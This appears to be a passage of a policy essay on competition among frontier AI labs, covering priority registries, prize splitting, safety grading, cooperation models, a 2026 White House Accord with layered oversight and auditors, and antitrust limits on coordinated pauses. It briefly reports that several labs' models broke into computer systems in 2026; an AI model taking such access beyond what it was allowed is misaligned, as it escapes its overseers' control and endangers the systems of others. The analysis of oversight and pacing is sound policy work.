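These letters did little harm because they stayed in an archive. A premature deposit in a registry is much less dangerous than a premature release, so it would still be an improvement if developers rushed to deposit instead of to release.

A lab could game a registry by depositing many guesses, such as both answers to an unsolved yes-or-no question, and opening only the correct ones. The French Academy limits each author to two letters a year. A registry for labs could require a full proof or test record and publish each lab's number of deposits. Haber and Stornetta also suggested time-stamping a daily log of all a company's documents, which would reveal whether any had later disappeared. Labs don't always disclose their failures now. When OpenAI published ten proofs in summer 2026 and said each had cost less than $2,000, Willison noted that it hadn't said how many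 other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

Secrecy can also delay the use of important work. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin deposited important work on probability in February 1940, while serving in the French army, and died a few months later. Nobody read the work until 2000. A registry could avoid long delays by cancelling a lab's claim to priority unless the lab published within, say, a year. It might also have to require labs to report dangerous capabilities to a regulator immediately.

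Above all, people have to give credit by the date of deposit. The Protein Data Bank already records secret, dated deposits, but structural biologists still rush because journals and colleagues mostly reward publication. EMBO's *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* describes a group of journals moving in this direction by accepting a preprint's date as evidence of priority, although a preprint reveals the work to everyone. Registration would have little effect for a commercial product, since customers can't buy a sealed file.

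### Split prizes, patent pools and buyouts

Prize committees can divide an award between winner and runner-up, which directly narrows the gap between their rewards. The French Academy did something similar when two Americans, Charles Jackson and William Morton, each claimed the discovery of ether anaesthesia. Jackson had sent the Academy a sealed letter about the discovery in 1846, and it gave both men a prize. In the earlier two-lab example, a 75/25 split removed most of the racing, though too equal a split would encourage labs to free-ride on each other.

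Fame is much harder to split than prize money. OpenAI didn't want the Navier–Stokes prize money, so dividing it would have changed nothing. Committees can still direct attention to people who did earlier work, as Fefferman did for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If reporters and prize committees regularly did the same, a lab would gain less from completing the last step a few days before anyone else.

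In a patent pool, such as the Shared AI License Foundation, members gain less from patenting a method first because the others can use it too. In a patent buyout, a government or charity pays the inventor and makes the invention free for everyone. Buyouts prevent losses like those Williams found for Celera's genes. But they don't slow the race to invent, because the first inventor still gets the money, and a generous payment could speed it up.

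Neither design would have much effect on frontier labs, which mostly aren't racing for patents. A buyer who wanted to end their commercial race would have to buy trade secrets instead. That would be extremely expensive, and the buyer couldn't easily tell whether a lab had withheld any.

### Publishing capability findings

If labs published all their capability findings at once, none could keep a technical lead, and Gan found that this would slow them to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Publishing this way is the only one of these designs that greatly reduces the commercial prize.

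The danger is that careless developers would read the findings too. Suppose that publishing lowers the chance of a catastrophe at each of three leading labs from 5% to 2%. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe then falls from about 14% to 6%. Suppose also that a fourth developer couldn't have built a system like theirs on its own, and would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did build one. Publishing then increases the overall risk if it gives this developer more than about an 18% chance of building the system. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a single reckless developer could cancel out a large improvement at the leading labs.

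Publication could also backfire among the leading labs. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take the least care when they are evenly matched, and sharing methods makes them more even. If labs could still win customers by launching a few weeks earlier, they might keep racing after sharing had made them evenly matched.

Labs could evade a duty to publish by leaving out the details that make a method work, or by publishing only once the method is out of date. Publishing methods for testing and controlling models seems safer because they help rivals take more care, though some also make models more useful.

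### Credit for safety work

Awards and public rankings could give labs prestige for being careful. Labs would then have something to lose by cutting tests, though the reward for launching first wouldn't shrink. A reputation for responsibility could help with hiring and sales, since some researchers and business customers prefer a lab they consider responsible. The labs' pauses after the break-ins of 2026 suggest they care about looking safe, at least when the public is paying attention.

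But a ranking has only one first place, so it could start another race. Letter grades like those in the Future of Life Institute's safety index avoid this, because every lab that meets the standard can get an A. Labs then gain nothing by making a rival look worse, and have less reason to keep useful safety methods to themselves.

The bigger problem is that labs would optimise for whatever the graders measure. In a simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues, rewarding scientists for negative results, which many reformers favour, led them to run smaller studies, because small studies often found nothing and still earned the reward. Similarly, a lab that got credit for each safety test its model passed would have reason to run many easy tests. If graders counted reported accidents against a lab, it might stop looking for them.

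Graders could reduce this problem by choosing the tests themselves, changing them often and keeping them secret until the lab had submitted its model. They could also give labs credit for finding and reporting serious flaws, and take credit away when outsiders found a flaw that the lab had hidden. All of this requires access that labs can currently refuse, so a lab that expected a poor grade could decline to take part.

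### Where credit is only part of the reward

The two-lab example gives a rough idea of how much less these reforms would slow a race to build a product than a race to prove a theorem. Suppose two labs are trying to prove a theorem, and the winner would get 95% of the total reward, nearly all of it credit. If scoop protection, registration and fairer reporting changed the split to 60/40, the expected time to a proof would rise from about 9 months to 25.

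Now suppose the labs are developing a product, customers alone would split the reward 90/10, and credit makes the split 95/5. Removing the whole effect of credit would then delay the product by about a month.

Scoop protection, joint announcements and dated registration suit mathematics and other scientific firsts, where an outsider can check what each side achieved and when. Registration might also help a little with models, by letting a lab that mainly wants recognition finish its tests before release. Credit for safety work could affect releases more, because it can influence which lab people work for or buy from. But a lab would delay a release to earn that credit only if the credit were worth more to it than the sales it lost by waiting.

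## Can labs slow down together, whatever their motives?

A rule that limited every lab's speed would slow labs whether they want customers or credit. It would also reassure a lab that hurries only because it distrusts its rivals. Nobody would need to know which motive matters most. The difficulty is getting every lab to accept the limit and keep to it.

### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

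Gan compared one lab slowing down alone with three labs slowing down together. If one lab alone cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50%, the baseline, to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

The table adds each lab's expected payoff, derived from Gan's equations and scaled so that a lab gets 100 when all three race. Labs outside the rule choose the speed that gives them the highest expected payoff.

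| Labs that follow the rule | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to a lab that follows it | Payoff to a lab that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – | 100 |
| One | 57% | 80 | 210 |
| Two | 17% | 180 | 570 |
| All three | 6% | 330 | – |

Each of the three labs does better by racing, whatever the other two do, but all three do far better if they all slow down than if they all race. A lab that slows down alone makes the world safer for its rivals, but its own chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%.

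A lab loses much less by taking a smaller step. Cutting its research share from 50% to 10% would lower its expected payoff by only about 2%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 68%. So a lab has little excuse for refusing modest restraint, even if its rivals keep racing. Its rivals may even speed up in response. In Gan's model with three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times what a lab is worth without it.

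### What makes cooperation hold

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. A company is more likely to take care if:

- it trusts its rivals to take care too
- it gains a lot when everyone takes care (a)
- it loses little if it takes care and its rivals don't (b)
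- it gains little by cheating careful rivals (c)
- it loses a lot when nobody takes care (d).

If p is the chance that a rival cooperates, a company should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

In the earlier example of two countries racing to AGI, a is 3, b is 0, c is 4 and d is 2. The condition then requires p to be above 2, which is impossible, so no amount of trust is enough until something reduces the reward for cheating. If a penalty lowers that reward, c, to 2.5, cooperation makes sense once p is above 80%. If insurance or outside help also raises b to 1, the threshold falls to 67%.

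Askell and colleagues point out that treating the problem as a single decision makes it look worse than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward cooperation and retaliate against cheating. They also note that the nuclear power industry's self-regulation has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

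*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies penalties in a model of two developers. Before the race, each can promise to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. Developers that work safely move at speed 1, and those that don't move at 1.5. A developer that keeps its promise can punish one that breaks it, which cuts the offender's speed by 1 but also slows the punisher.

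When punishing slowed the punisher only a little, developers who made promises and punished cheats did best at intermediate levels of risk. When it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made promises and broke them. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results, though a lighter penalty worked less well. Han and colleagues conclude that promises can work without a general ban on risky development, as long as somebody punishes those who break them.

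They also let developers who make no promise take risks freely, and count this as a good result when the risk is low. But in their model, a setback hurts only the careless developer. If a setback could hurt the public, letting developers opt out would be much harder to defend.

The penalty needed to deter cheating could be large. In Gan's model, a lab that broke a common rule while the other two kept it would raise its payoff from 330 to 570. A penalty that was sure to be imposed would have to reduce that payoff by more than 240 to deter the lab. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be more than 480.

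### Promises, joint research and petitions

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It suggested this might apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. A careful leader that believed the promise could slow down to run more tests without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

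However, OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or specify when one is close to AGI. Labs that justify their speed by calling competitors careless are unlikely to decide that one of them deserves help. OpenAI would also face no penalty for breaking the promise, so by Han and colleagues' reasoning the promise is weak.

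Joint safety research requires less trust. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Such tests can reveal problems that a lab's own staff have missed, but Felstead points out that these covered only models already on the market. Labs could cooperate further by testing each other's unreleased models, reporting near misses and sharing computing power for safety work.

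Joint safety research makes it easier for labs to be careful but doesn't reduce the rewards of speed, so labs may respond by going faster. Gan found that making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace. But racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. Joint research would still make everyone safer, but by less than if labs didn't speed up.

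In 2026, labs and their employees began to call for ways to limit the speed of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed within a day or so.

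*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the petition asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate pause. The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

In September, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect existing companies and their profits.

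That criticism deserves some weight, because a rule that slowed everyone equally would help preserve the leaders' position. But labs that weren't trying to protect a lead would also have reason to support a rule, as the table shows. A lab's support is therefore weak evidence about its motives, and signing a petition requires it to give up very little. A better test would be whether it accepts inspectors and penalties.

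### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

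The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It originally had no deadlines either, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
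| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Such controls would address break-ins like those that several labs' models carried out in 2026.

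Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed, and a lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Gan then supposes that audits push every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%. Racing labs would use the rest for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs devoted the same share to safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but leave the labs free to race.

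A fall of 21 percentage points would be a great achievement for a voluntary agreement. Gan's argument also assumes that an audit can't delay anything. If an auditor could stop a training run until the lab fixed a problem, the audit would limit speed, at least for careless labs. The accord gives auditors no such power, but a later law could.

### What competition law allows

American law makes it risky for labs to agree among themselves to pause. Courts normally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as automatically illegal, whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach called the rule of reason.

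Felstead applied this to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which all labs pause related work when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| How the pause comes about | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Little legal risk, because there is no agreement |
| The labs sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk that a court would treat it as an illegal limit on output |
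| Each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, who tells them when to pause | Still risky, though independent and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason |
| A law or regulation requires the pause | Lawful |

For example, OpenAI's Charter promises that in some circumstances it would stop competing with another lab and help it instead. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing by its own decision, but helping the other lab would probably require that lab's consent. The two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI withdrew from the market.

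Felstead thinks labs can probably test each other's models, share reports of accidents and build models for safety research legally, as long as they avoid discussing prices and launch dates. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research, already guarantees the rule of reason for many such projects, but it probably doesn't cover pauses. Felstead suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers and that outsiders can review.

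Regulators could also publish guidance, which would be quicker than a new law. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. But guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits, and one already accuses four labs of coordinating to slow AI development. Even a weak case can deter cooperation if defending against it is expensive.

Antitrust law's usual objection to limits on output only partly applies to a pacing rule. In Gan's model, labs shift computing power from capability research to serving customers, who get more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. The model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would be better off overall.

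Competition law therefore gives labs a good reason to ask the government for a common rule instead of negotiating one themselves. An individual lab can always slow down on its own, so competition law is a poor excuse for not doing so.

### Hidden progress and foreign rivals

A shared rule works only if labs can tell whether others are following it. Labs use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not know what those models can do. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

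Counting a lab's chips wouldn't be enough, because the same chips can serve customers, improve a model or test its safety. Inspectors would have to see what the lab was running on them and judge borderline cases, since an experiment meant to make a model more reliable may also make it more capable. The accord's auditors could perhaps learn to do this, but the companies haven't agreed to let them check research spending or to publish what they find.

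American labs and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, according to Axios. The two-lab row of the earlier table roughly shows what would happen if the third lab were foreign and refused to join. If that lab knew its rivals had slowed, it would do best to cut its own research share to about 3.5%, because it could take more care and still finish years ahead. The chance of catastrophe would then be 17%. If it carried on at 50%, the chance would be about 39%, still well below the 75% of an unrestricted race.

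So restraint can still reduce the shared danger when there is a foreign rival. But the lab that stayed out would have about an 86% chance of winning the prize, and anyone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe would reject that bargain. The calculation assumes that the foreign lab fears a catastrophe as much as the others do and is no more careless than they are.

An international rule would be better, but the institutions for one are at an early stage. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026) reports that the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization signed their agreement in July. China says the new body will promote international cooperation and governance in AI, which falls far short of inspections that both Chinese and American labs would accept.

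### Where credit still matters

Labs would still want to be first under a common rule, because one of them would still reach each milestone first. But credit would probably tempt them to cheat much less than the commercial prize does. In Gan's baseline, a lab that secretly broke the rule would gain about 70%. If the only prize were credit worth 5% of the industry's value, as in the earlier example, it would gain about 7%. A moderate fine or a public scandal might then deter it, unless a lead of a few days would win all the credit.

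Cheating for credit is also harder to hide than cheating for profit. A lab can secretly use an advance to improve its products, but it has to announce a result to get credit for it. Inspectors could then ask how much computing power the result required.

Dated registration would let labs wait before releasing a result, but it could also let a lab break the rule, register what it found, and claim priority years later when nobody was checking. A registry could prevent this by requiring proof that the work had stayed within the limit. Journals and prize committees could also refuse to honour results obtained by breaking the rule. Han and colleagues suggest damage to reputation as one way of punishing broken promises, and this would hurt a lab most if it had cheated to gain reputation.

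Credit may do more to delay an agreement than to break one. A lab that expects to reach a famous milestone in March would prefer a rule that starts in April. If each lab has a milestone coming up, they could all sincerely support a limit and still keep postponing it. Labs that are behind may also object that a rule would lock in the current order and leave them no chance to be first at anything. Setting the start date well in advance would help prevent postponement, though it might cause a rush beforehand. Letting labs that are behind move somewhat faster would help address their objection, but it would also bring the competitors closer together.
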